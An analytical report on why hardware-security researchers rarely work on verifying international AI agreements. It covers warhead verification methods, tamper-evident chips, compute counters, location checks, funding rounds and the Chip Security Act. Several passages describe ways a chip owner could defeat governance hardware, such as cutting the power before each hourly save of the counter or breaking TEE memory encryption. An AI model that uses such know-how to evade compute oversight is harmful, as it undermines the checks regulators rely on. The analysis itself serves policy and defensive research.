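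The neural network is the most serious threat. Extrapolating from their results, Tobisch and colleagues estimate that 11 million responses would be enough to break the 20-mirror system. An owner could collect these in about eight weeks, while warheads stay in storage for years. More mirrors would help, because the number of responses needed rises steeply, from 3 million for 16 mirrors to 11 million for 20. If that trend continued, protecting a room for ten years would take roughly 40 mirrors, but this estimate goes far beyond the data and assumes that attackers do not find a better method.

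### How the collaborations began

In *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014), Glaser traces the warhead project to a lunch with David Dobkin, a computer scientist who was then a Princeton dean. Glaser told him that he wanted to verify a warhead without learning anything about it, and Dobkin replied that computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof. Glaser's reading led him to Barak, a cryptographer who had taught at Princeton. The project also needed neutrons, so Glaser then approached Goldston, a physicist with whom he had taught a class and whose laboratory already had a neutron source.

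"What we really want to do is count warheads," Glaser said. The problem was specific enough to explain briefly, and it came from a known gap in the New START treaty, which limited deployed strategic weapons but left out more than 4,000 other warheads in each country's arsenal.

The first grants were small. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) lists $100,000 from the State Department and $162,500 from Global Zero, a disarmament group. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, later committed $3.5 million over five years. According to CASA's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, the agency also helped fund the mirror experiment, along with the Carnegie Corporation, the German Research Foundation and several others.

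The results appeared in *Nature*, *Nature Communications* and *PLOS ONE*, which scientists in many fields read. Princeton University says the 2014 paper prompted other research centres to start similar projects. Cryptographers also took up the theory. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) mention follow-up work by Fisch, Freund and Naor.

These accounts come from successful teams and their universities, so they cannot show how many similar conversations produced no research. The experiments are also not independent of one another, since Glaser is an author of all three and Philippe of two. The experiments show that one persistent group at Princeton could bring in cryptographers and, by 2023, hardware-security researchers, but they are weaker evidence that the security field would take up treaty work without such a group.

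### Where warheads and chips differ

The world has about 13,000 nuclear warheads. Baker and colleagues considered replacing 4 million H100 chips, about 300 for every warhead. A careful, hour-long inspection is reasonable for a warhead but would be practical for only a small sample of AI chips.

Warheads in storage also stay still, and the mirror system treats any change to the room as a possible violation. Tobisch and colleagues name data centres as a possible use but did not test the system in one. If 5 per cent of chips needed a repair each year, as in the earlier example, a hall of 10,000 chips would need 500 repairs, more than one a day. Each repair could invalidate the inspector's whole list of responses and require another visit.

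The largest difference between verifying warheads and verifying AI chips is that the chips have lawful uses. Inspectors can count an object under a treaty once they know it is a warhead, but identifying a chip as a registered H100 does not show whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Power draw is also a physical measurement, but a chip's operator can change it by changing the program, whereas a warhead's owner can shield some of the radiation but cannot change what the plutonium emits.

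Zero-knowledge comparison might still help inspectors check an AI accelerator whose maker will not publish the design. An inspector could compare it with a reference chip without seeing the layout of either. The method would need far finer detail than a test with 2-inch cubes provides, and it would miss a trojan in the factory's mask, because the reference chip would contain the same trojan.

The mirror system could be useful sooner. If an agreement required a state to take some of its chips out of service, the state could put them in sealed storage, where they would need no repairs and nobody would have a lawful reason to move them.

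## What the publication record shows, and how it might be explained

Hardware-security researchers helped build the room of mirrors for inspecting stored warheads, but comparable work on AI agreements is hard to find. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester argues that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write nearly all the governance literature without engaging closely with the technology, while engineers who study hardware security rarely consider governance. Ansari reviewed both literatures but gives no count to support the claim.

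### Sizing up the two fields

The document library behind VeriChat, a University of Florida chatbot for engineers who check chip designs for security flaws, gives a rough idea of how large the field of hardware security is. To build it, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026, *VeriChat*) listed 225 topics and used each as a search query for a program that collects documents from the web. They checked by hand that every document fitted its topic and removed duplicates, which left 28,221 documents, or about 125 per topic.

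The library suggests that the field has produced tens of thousands of documents. It is only a rough guide, because it includes articles as well as research papers and leaves out work that is not openly available. New work also appears quickly. NDSS, a large general security conference, accepted 265 papers for 2026, though most conferences of this kind cover software more than hardware.

In late 2026, five searches of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication, returned only 18 distinct papers. The searches covered hardware-enabled governance, compute verification, attacks on governance hardware, tamper detection for accelerators, and attestation for regulators. Only one of the 18, a 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues, clearly dealt with AI agreements and had hardware-security professors among its authors. Six of its ten authors are hardware-security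 academics at universities in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands. The other four worked at Oxford University, the RAND Corporation, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

Dividing one by 28,221 would give a dramatic but meaningless figure, because the Florida team collected everything it could find on 225 topics, while the arXiv searches returned a short list of close matches and did not establish who wrote every paper. The arXiv searches also did not cover the proceedings of the main conferences (CHES, HOST, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and CCS) or the preprint archive of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. There may well be a handful of relevant papers there.

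Random sampling would not settle the matter either. If somebody read 300 of VeriChat's documents and found none on AI agreements, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of the library, or 282 documents, dealt with the subject. Reading every abstract from a few conferences would be better. At three minutes each, one person could read NDSS's 265 in about 13 hours. Using a chatbot instead would be risky. When Saha and colleagues asked ChatGPT for tools that detect power leakage in chip designs, it described one tool wrongly, partly misrepresented another, and made up a third.

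### Relevant work under other names

A keyword search would be an unreliable way to count the relevant papers. In hardware security, "verification" usually means checking a chip design, as it does throughout VeriChat, and "key agreement" is a way for two computers to establish a shared secret. A search for "verification" and "agreement" would therefore return many papers unrelated to treaties and miss useful papers written for other purposes.

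Some of these papers concern monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp, who identified AI training from a GPU's power supply, cite two university projects that used similar signals for defence. In 2019, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues used an embedded device's electromagnetic emissions to check what software it was running. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues used a GPU's magnetic field to detect cryptojacking, the hijacking of someone's GPU to mine cryptocurrency. Detecting hidden mining is closely related to detecting hidden training. DARPA has also had a programme on this kind of monitoring, Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security.

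Other papers concern attestation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a company to prove facts about a large model to a regulator or customer without revealing the model or its training data. The system runs in the protected modes of an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. It can certify, for example, that a model was trained on a particular dataset by a particular procedure, which a treaty verifier might also want to know.

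The dataset is too large for protected memory, so the system has to check each record as training uses it. Training usually draws records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a hash that depends only on which records appear and how often. For example, suppose three records have the fingerprints 5, 9 and 2. Adding them gives 16 in any order, while replacing a record would normally change the total. Real schemes use enormous numbers so that nobody can find a different set with the same total. The system slowed common operations by less than 11 per cent. It extends an approach that *Laminator* (2024) applied to smaller models.

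Some university researchers do use the language of AI governance. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the University of Cambridge, describes a protocol that runs a safety test on a secret model inside a TEE, publishes the signed result, and lets users check that they are talking to the tested model. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Ma and Forzani at Princeton with two colleagues, describes GPU controls that would slow a dangerous AI system by restricting its access to memory. The paper notes that people in AI safety have discussed when to intervene in hardware and who should have the power to do so, but have left computer architects to work out how.

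The claim that universities ignore the subject is therefore too broad. It is more accurate to say that this newer work mostly leaves out owners who attack their own hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude memory-bus interposers and swapped GPUs from the attacks they consider. Ma and Forzani allow for a human attacker with physical access to the chip but assume that nobody can alter the chip itself. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. Later in 2025, *TEE.fail* got round that encryption on Intel and AMD servers, the two alternatives that Schnabl and colleagues suggest for their design.

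A cheating state would look for these openings, and hardware-security laboratories are good at finding them. So although the gap is smaller than a simple count suggests, it is in the work for which these researchers would be hardest to replace.

Governance researchers also neglect academic hardware security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years. It cites the CNAS report and the company TamperSec as previous work. This list is not presented as complete, but it includes none of the enclosures and seals that university researchers have tested and written about in published papers.

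### A taste for attacks

A common explanation is that reviewers reward new attacks on real products, so researchers have little reason to design verification systems. Some evidence supports this. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that most published work on side channels concerns attacks. In 2026, NDSS gave a Distinguished Paper Award to Xiao, Feng and colleagues for a long-range method of inferring a neural network's architecture from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. The method extracts a secret, although a verifier could use the same emissions to check a declaration.

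Other evidence suggests that the field also rewards work other than new attacks. Intel gives an annual award for published hardware-security research, and neither of its 2024 winners was simply a new attack. One was a 2008 paper on running code from mutually distrusting parties on the same machine, which is close to what an AI agreement requires. The other showed that researchers had misunderstood why a known attack worked. Of the first four papers on HOST's *Accepted Papers (Preliminary List)* for 2026, three propose defences and one proposes an attack. Four titles are far too few to describe a conference, but they show that its reviewers accept defensive work.

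The calls for papers also leave some room for work on governance. USENIX (2026) invites work on all areas of systems security and privacy. The IACR, which runs CHES, asks for papers that organize existing research, including ones that reasonably question earlier assumptions. An author could write such a paper on which published tamper protections still work when the owner is the attacker.

This openness has limits. According to *Conference Information*, an independent listing of conferences, the chairs of USENIX Security may reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to the security or privacy of computers. A paper on breaking a compute meter would easily meet this requirement, but one on how often inspectors should visit might not, even if its answer were more urgently needed for an agreement.

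The publication record shows that papers on attacks win prizes. Reviewers may also be rejecting work on AI agreements, but this is conjecture. A list of accepted papers cannot show whether reviewers reject such work or researchers never submit it, and conferences do not normally publish their rejections.

### Nothing definite to attack

A security result needs a precise claim, such as that an attacker with a given kind of access and budget cannot make a counter run backwards. No AI agreement written so far would provide such a claim.

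O'Gara and colleagues list seven quantities that a licensing scheme for AI chips might meter, including floating-point and integer operations, data moved to memory or between chips, energy and clock cycles. Some researchers prefer clock cycles because they are easy to track, but there is no settled choice. A university group could spend three years building a clock-cycle counter and then find that the parties to an agreement had decided to limit data transfers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, deliberately leaves open both the level of any compute threshold and the type of chip it would cover. That is sensible in a survey, but engineers need both details before they can build a working mechanism.

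Researchers do respond when a specification exists. The CV of Aysu, one of the professors who worked on O'Gara's report, lists at least four papers on FALCON, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. FALCON's specification is public, so anyone can build it, attack it, and compare their results with other people's. Laws can have a similar effect. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as a reason for their work, since it requires companies to show that their models have certain properties.

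The warhead researchers had no treaty text either, but they could state their problem in one sentence. Checking that a state keeps its promises about AI is a much vaguer problem.

The lack of a specification probably explains much of the missing work on meters and protocols, but less of the missing work on physical security. Almost any agreement that relied on the chips themselves would need secure boot, protected keys and tamper evidence. Researchers could study all of these now, and they have some practical experience to build on. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used existing hardware security features in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

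### Smart cards and edge devices

Another possible cause is that much of the literature studies smart cards and microcontrollers, which, as O'Gara and colleagues noted, differ from the high-power chips an agreement would cover. AI accelerators also run at gigahertz speeds and combine several pieces of silicon in one package, so adapting existing tamper protections to them may take substantial work.

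The field has been moving towards AI, however. The first four titles on HOST's list all concern AI models or the chips that run them, and one is about an attack that flips bits in large language models. Aysu has a grant on fault injection in AI chiplets (2025 to 2027) and shares another on attacks against AI accelerators (2025 to 2028).

Much of this work still concerns small devices. One of the four HOST papers is about protecting a processor for "edge" AI, which runs on local devices such as cameras and phones instead of in a data centre. Aysu's list also includes a Navy project on edge AI and a Google project on the Edge TPU, the chip that *TPUXtract* attacked. The mismatch is well documented and helps explain why nobody has tested the university enclosures around an AI accelerator. But it doesn't explain the overall shortage of papers on agreements well, because hardware-security researchers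 who already study AI chips rarely write about agreements either.

### Closed designs and expensive chips

Closed firmware and the price of a tapeout limit what universities can do with AI accelerators, but researchers have found ways around both. Ma and Forzani ran their experiments on a simulated Nvidia A100 rather than a real GPU. They restricted parts of its memory system and measured how much slower language models ran. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. One of the four controls they selected came from an undergraduate thesis by their co-author Lauren Malek.

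Access to real chips is also improving. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran their prototype on an H100. Gargiulo and Kulp used an H200 belonging to Amodo Design, which provides GPUs already fitted with measuring equipment for security research. Manufacturers sometimes donate equipment, and Aysu's CV lists donations from Xilinx and Nvidia.

None of this helps a laboratory that wants to grind open a $30,000 accelerator or inject faults into a dozen of them. Cost and secrecy therefore explain some gaps well, especially the lack of public fault-injection tests on data-centre AI chips. They can't explain why so few people have simulated a compute meter or written a proof about one, work that needs little more than salaries and ordinary computers.

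### What the grants pay for

Aysu's CV, dated October 2025, lists 25 awards of research funding and donated equipment. At least seven concern the security of AI models or AI hardware. Others cover post-quantum cryptography, power systems, education and the semiconductor supply chain. No title mentions AI governance, treaties or compliance by chip owners.

Most of the funders had other aims. The US National Science Foundation appears most often, and others include the Navy, the Department of Energy, Google and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry body. Organisations like these mostly want to protect hardware they own, make or buy. Intel is open about this in its award criteria, which list a meaningful impact on the hardware-security industry, "including technologies created by Intel". But its suggested topics include trusted supply chains and tools for verifying designs, which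 would both be useful under an agreement.

A grant's title only loosely indicates what its holder works on. Aysu worked on O'Gara's report while holding several grants on other subjects, so those grants did not prevent it. One CV is also a very small sample, and it is biased because it belongs to someone who took part. The CVs of researchers who declined, or who had never heard of the subject, would be better evidence.

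The length of grants may also influence the field in a subtler way. A professor normally gives a topic to a doctoral student, who then needs funding until the thesis is finished. Three of Aysu's doctoral students each took four or five years, but all but one of the 25 awards lasted three years or less. A student therefore depends on a succession of grants, which makes it risky to start on a subject that only one or two funders support. That risk is an inference, but it would make established topics attractive even to a professor who found AI agreements more interesting.

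### Where the papers appear

Academic careers depend partly on publishing in well-regarded venues. CORE, a widely used ranking of computing conferences, gives USENIX Security an A*, its top grade. *Conference Information* lists CHES as an A in CORE and a B in the China Computer Federation's ranking. Workshops generally have no grade.

Much of the governance literature appears outside this system. Baker and colleagues published a RAND working paper, and Petrie and colleagues wrote a report for a government agency. According to Gargiulo and Kulp's reference list, the O'Gara report appeared at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, where it earned a spotlight talk. Rahman and Tajdari's 2026 study of GPU telemetry appeared at the following year's workshop. These are reasonable places for governance papers, but few hardware-security specialists are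 likely to come across them there.

It is harder to show that this puts researchers off. Aysu's CV lists the O'Gara report among its peer-reviewed conference and workshop papers, so the work earned some academic credit, but all ten of the CV's honours for individual papers come from hardware or cryptographic-engineering conferences and journals. Aysu became an associate professor in 2024, and the report appeared in 2025. That sequence is consistent with researchers waiting for promotion before trying unfamiliar subjects, but also with many other explanations.

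The strongest argument against this explanation comes from arms control, where the warhead studies appeared in journals that any tenure committee would recognise. A striking enough result on AI agreements might also be published in such journals. Negative results and careful reviews of old methods probably would not be, although an agreement would depend heavily on both.

### Chips that police their owners

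Some researchers may stay away because they dislike the idea of a chip that reports on its owner or refuses to work without permission, especially if they have spent their careers protecting people's devices from intrusion. Huang's infrared method, for example, is for owners who want to inspect their own hardware. But he was not writing about AI agreements, and it would be unfair to count him as an opponent of them.

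O'Gara and colleagues warn that these mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance, suppress legitimate activities and restrict personal freedom, and that concentrating so much control in regulators' hands is itself risky. These concerns are strongest for mechanisms that let an outside authority switch chips off or slow them down. A meter that only adds evidence to a sealed log gives that authority much less power, so a researcher might refuse to work on a remote off-switch but agree to work on the log.

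The same objection may have a political version. O'Gara and colleagues want rules "agreed by democratic nations", and Longview Philanthropy lists enforcing American export controls among the uses it has in mind. A laboratory in China would have reason to avoid a project whose results might first be used against Chinese companies. Some American or European researchers might also hesitate, because a tool built for a treaty could just as easily serve one side's trade policy.

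Rivalry between China and the United States has not generally kept their security researchers apart. The first paper on NDSS's 2026 list has authors from Zhejiang University, Alibaba and the University of Chicago. The first paper on USENIX's list for the first round of its 2026 conference comes from several Chinese institutions and the University of Waterloo in Canada. The two lists at least show that researchers from China and North America already write papers together and submit them to the same reviewers.

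It seems very likely that some hardware-security researchers hold principled objections, but how many do, and whether they have turned down work as a result, is conjecture. A short anonymous survey would be more informative than inferring their views from conference programmes.

### What money could change

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if a funder simply offered hardware-security laboratories more money to work on AI agreements.

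| If the main cause is... | More money alone would... | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive chips | Help quickly | Little, apart from permission to publish |
| Grants on other topics | Help, if researchers expected it to last | Several funders, or one long commitment |
| Experience with low-power devices | Help slowly | Time to learn, and engineers who understand cooling |
| Closed designs | Help a little, by paying for reverse engineering | Cooperation from chipmakers |
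| No specification | Produce work on incompatible assumptions | A published reference design with a stated attacker |
| Reviewers' preferences | Produce reports more than conference papers | Reviewers who know the subject, or new venues |
| Career incentives | Attract senior researchers more than junior ones | Recognition from departments and conferences |
| Objections of principle | Change little, and perhaps increase suspicion | Limits on what the mechanism can do, and on who controls it |

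Funding conditions also matter. Longview Philanthropy asked for work that applies to leading Nvidia GPUs and could be deployed within one to five years. These conditions are understandable from a funder that wants results soon, and they suit projects such as a retrofitted enclosure or an attack on existing secure boot. A proof about a small open processor, or a study of how seals age over a decade, would be harder to fit within them, although universities are unusually well placed to do both.

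A simpler explanation may be that nobody has asked hardware-security researchers to work on AI agreements. Longview describes hardware security, cryptography, AI safety, machine learning and government as "fields that don't typically interact". The one paper from the arXiv searches that brought hardware-security professors into the subject grew out of a workshop they attended in August 2024. The Princeton warhead project began with a lunch. If lack of contact is the main cause, spending a modest amount on introductions could achieve more than a large research fund that specialists never hear about.

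The evidence is too thin to rank the causes with much confidence. Lack of contact and the missing specification look like the most important, since researchers have worked on both AI hardware and arms control when given a well-defined problem. Cost looks overrated as an obstacle, except for destructive tests. Reviewers and tenure committees plausibly play a role, but there is almost no documented evidence of it. A funder could learn something about this cheaply by asking a few laboratories to submit good papers on treaty hardware to CHES or USENIX Security and publish the reviews, whatever the outcome.

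## Workshops, grants and programmes for hardware-security researchers

Since 2024, a few organisations have invited hardware-security researchers to meetings about governing AI chips and offered money for work on the subject. Most of these efforts are too recent to assess fully, but they already show who has taken part and what funders wanted to pay for.

### The August 2024 workshop

The report by O'Gara and colleagues grew out of a workshop for people from hardware security, machine learning and policy. Six of its authors were hardware-security academics: Vincent Immler of Oregon State University, Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State, Kanad Basu of the University of Texas at Dallas, Shivam Bhasin of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Stjepan Picek of Radboud University and Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland. At least four already had relevant results. Immler had helped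 develop the battery-free envelope, and Aysu, Bhasin and Picek had worked on extracting neural networks from small chips.

The workshop mainly produced research questions. Several concern how to limit the number of chips that can work together, which would help enforce a training cap. One option is a "fixed set", in which each chip can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its group. The other is an adjustable limit, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with and refuses to connect to more than a permitted number. Only a trusted authority can change that number.

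A fixed set of chips is simpler, but some chips in any large cluster will fail and need replacing. O'Gara and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a secure way to change which chips belong to a group. This is one of seven open questions they list about cluster configuration alone.

Their discussion of counters is even closer to something a laboratory could build. A count of operations rises too fast for a chip to save every change in flash memory, which is slow to write and wears out. The chip could instead save the count once an hour and use a capacitor to power one last save when the electricity fails. But if an operator disabled the capacitor and cut the power 59 minutes after every start-up, the chip would never save a higher count, however much it computed.

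Rounding the count up by an hour's work at each start-up would close this loophole, but every restart would then use up part of an honest operator's allowance. A university group could build both versions on an FPGA and attack them without a chipmaker's help.

O'Gara and colleagues also address the problem that no agreement yet specifies what to build. Because hardware changes take years to reach the market, they want researchers to prepare a set of tools that governments can later adopt or reject. This is a good reason to start early, though a laboratory may still work on a tool that nobody adopts.

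### Who carried on

O'Gara and colleagues presented their report at ICML on 19 July 2025, eleven months after the workshop, in a ten-minute talk.

Two of the ten authors clearly continued to work on hardware governance. James Petrie, then at the Future of Life Institute, co-wrote the flexHEG reports of April 2025, and Gabriel Kulp co-wrote the 2026 study that identified AI training from a GPU's power cables. But both were already working in the field by the time of the workshop, so their later papers are not evidence that it recruited anyone.

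The six academics are a better test. Aysu's CV still listed no grant for AI governance more than a year after the workshop, but professors can work on a subject without a dedicated grant. A follow-up would have to check each academic's papers and their students' thesis topics, which often change first.

When the report appeared, Kulp was a technology and security policy fellow at RAND and was also affiliated with Oregon State, so he had colleagues in both fields. His 2026 study required knowledge of both, because it applied a hardware-security measurement to an AI governance question. One career can't show that fellowships work in general, but a longer stay in the other field seems more likely than a single meeting to lead to a study like this.

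### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's flexHEG round

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version of the flexHEG design in the same month as the workshop. Two of the four authors worked at ARIA, the British agency that later commissioned the longer series, including the part on international security by Aarne and Petrie. The design gave donors something more specific to fund than "verification".

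A funding round devoted to flexHEGs followed in the second half of 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes how it worked. Four advisers, called recommenders, estimated how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. For example, an applicant's first $100,000 might pay for an essential engineer, while the fifth $100,000 might only buy a second oscilloscope. The donors decided how far to rely on each recommender, and a computer program used these judgements to simulate different ways of dividing the money.

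The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. That suits a new field, where a majority may not recognise a good idea. But with only four recommenders, one person's contacts and tastes can strongly affect who gets money.

The recommended grants totalled about $4.1 million. The funders were two private donors, Jaan Tallinn and Blake Borgeson, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

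| Recipients | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies: Amodo Design, Earendil (two projects), TamperSec | $2,699,000 | $0 | $333,000 | $3,032,000 | 74% |
| Universities: Southern California, Oregon State, Worcester Polytechnic with Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $956,000 | $60,000 | $1,016,000 | 25% |
| Research institutes: Mila, Center for AI Safety | $0 | $44,000 | $7,000 | $51,000 | 1% |

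FLI provided 94 per cent of the universities' total, and other donors provided the remaining $60,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not explain the split in its account. FLI may have preferred academic work or found it easier to make grants to non-profit institutions.

The largest university grant was $512,000, for the University of Southern California. Oregon State University was to receive $271,000, slightly more than the price of the laser equipment that researchers used against the RP2350 microcontroller. A third grant of $233,000 was to be split between Worcester Polytechnic Institute, with about $155,000, and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with about $78,000. The three grants together were less than a third of the $3.5 million that the National Nuclear Security Administration committed to the Princeton warhead research.

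These figures are recommendations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons and that others might be added. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that the institute took part in the round but does not name the recipients. Neither document shows which universities were paid. The recommendations list the purpose of each university grant only as "general support", without naming a laboratory. Immler's laboratory is an obvious candidate for the Oregon State money, but that is a guess.

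Several institutions on the list, including Oregon State, the Center for AI Safety and FLI (this time as a donor), also appear among the affiliations of the workshop report's authors. The overlap suggests that outreach in 2024 mostly reached people who were one or two introductions away, though new fields often start with such a small circle.

Universities may also benefit from the large share that went to companies. Amodo Design, which received the largest single grant ($1,229,000), owned the H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp used in their 2026 study. The grant was for general support, so it may not have paid for that equipment. Still, a company that lends out GPUs already fitted with sensors could help more academics than if a few universities each bought one GPU.

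### Longview's call for proposals

Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through its call. The call was due to stay open until 6 June 2025 and has since closed. Researchers from any country could begin with a 300-word note that should take less than an hour to write. Longview also offered to help promising applicants develop a plan and find collaborators. This help may have been as useful as the money to a professor who had never worked on AI agreements.

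Attack testing was the part of the call best suited to hardware-security laboratories. Longview wanted people to attack the secure boot, key storage and protected execution of leading AI chips such as the H100, and was especially interested in flaws that a manufacturer cannot repair after production. Nobody appears to have published this kind of experiment for a data-centre accelerator.

Longview considered three ways to organise the attacks.

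| Format | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated team | Can spend months on one chip | Covers only the techniques its members know |
| A closed competition among vetted teams | Brings in several kinds of expertise, with time and money for each | Excludes talented outsiders |
| An open competition | Anyone can enter, as with the RP2350 | Few entrants can afford to ruin an accelerator |

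The advantages and drawbacks in the table are inferences, but they favour the closed competition when chips are expensive. A university could enter without paying for the hardware, and the organisers could record what each team tried, which would make a failed attack more informative. Longview also wanted results that would convince people without technical training. That is difficult because "nobody broke it" is weak evidence of security.

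Longview's call also sought a prototype location check for Nvidia GPUs that could place a chip to within about 100 to 500 kilometres. The call gives 5 milliseconds as an example target for the chip's reply to a server. A signal at the speed of light could travel 750 kilometres each way in that time, so the reply would guarantee only that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. To guarantee 500 kilometres with one server, the reply would have to arrive within 3.3 milliseconds. The prototype would therefore need servers close to the data centres, or several servers whose overlapping ranges narrow down the chip's location.

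A first prototype relied on the server's CPU being secure. Later in 2025, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from protected server CPUs, which makes it more urgent to have the GPU sign the reply itself. That change would be a good joint project for people who know Nvidia's firmware and people who attack such systems.

Longview also considered seeding a focused research organisation, with full-time staff at one site, to produce working flexHEGs within two to three years. It suggested an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million, the same range as the budget for the whole call. Petrie and Aarne's lowest estimate was 52 person-years, so even $10 million would provide only about $190,000 per person-year for salaries, equipment and manufacturing. Longview was looking for founders with industry experience, so the project might have drawn money away from university laboratories.

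The awards would show whether Longview's call mainly funded attack testing or a new organisation. If most of the money went to attack testing, the call could have brought in more hardware-security academics than the flexHEG round did. If it went to a new organisation, the main effect might have been that the organisation hired a few of those academics' students.

### Meetings in Washington

Longview also offered to pay for workshops and conferences, and others were already organising them. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, held a conference with CNAS, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation in Washington on 31 May and 1 June 2025. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) lists sessions on hardware-enabled mechanisms, verification, export controls and data-centre security, and on other topics such as energy and defence. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical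 Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025), reports that more than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers attended.

Total attendance is a poor measure of recruitment. If 15 of the 150 attendees were hardware-security academics, the conference attracted more of them than appear on the August 2024 workshop's author list. If only two were, it was mostly a meeting of people who already worked on policy. Organisers could easily clarify this by publishing how many participants came from each field and asking participants a year later what they had worked on since.

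A conference in Washington attracts academics who are already curious enough about policy to attend, whereas a session at CHES or HOST would reach people who had come to hear about fault injection and might never have thought about treaties. It would also introduce the problem to the field's reviewers, who will have to judge any papers that follow.

### How long to wait for results

By December 2026, a grant from the 2024 round could have produced a prototype or a workshop paper, but probably not a doctoral thesis. Aysu's students took four or five years to finish, so a student who started in autumn 2025 would graduate in 2029 or 2030. A lack of theses today would therefore not indicate failure, though it would be more worrying if there were no prototypes, particularly from companies that could hire experienced engineers immediately.

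The flexHEG round and the largest budget Longview mentioned come to about $14 million, spread over many projects. That is near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range of $10 million to $100 million for a single working flexHEG. The grants are large enough to show whether good laboratories are interested, but too small to be expected to produce a working flexHEG.

For now, the best measure of these programmes is probably whether researchers keep working on AI governance. A researcher may write a single paper only because money was available, but a professor who takes on a second student in the subject, or applies to a different funder to continue, has decided that it is worth more than one grant.

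### Whether a law would create demand

A legal requirement gives companies a reason to pay for security that lasts even if donors lose interest. In 2024, CNAS proposed that NIST, the American standards agency, coordinate research on governance mechanisms for chips. Laboratories lack a definite target, and a NIST standard could provide one, as FIPS 140-3 does for hardware security modules.

Congress has concentrated on smuggling instead. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop exported AI chips from reaching China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not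 yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use a "chip security mechanism", which need not involve new hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which software, physical security and periodic audits would also qualify. The Commerce Department would choose among them. ZDNet Korea reports that some existing business practices would count and that the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch.

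Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also compares the deadlines with those in the original bill. The last column applies if the Act becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines unchanged.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
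| Official assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman considers these deadlines far too slow, though the first is too fast for a university. The mechanisms due within a year must use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, so companies will look for existing products. The later assessment is more promising for research, because four years is about the length of a doctorate. But the Commerce Department could decide not to require anything stronger, so a laboratory could not count on having a customer at the end.

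Companies have been quicker than academic researchers to see an opportunity. In June 2026, three firms that develop location-tracking technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill to prevent AI chip smuggling, and acknowledged that they would benefit from it. This account comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays an NBC report.

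Nvidia's position has also shifted under pressure. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions.

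Soon afterwards, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, the software can track the location of processors for American government audits. The timing suggests that the prospect of a law can lead a company to deploy a product within months, although Nvidia was also facing questions from senators about its export compliance. The timing is not evidence that the law will fund academic research, since Nvidia could supply the software itself.

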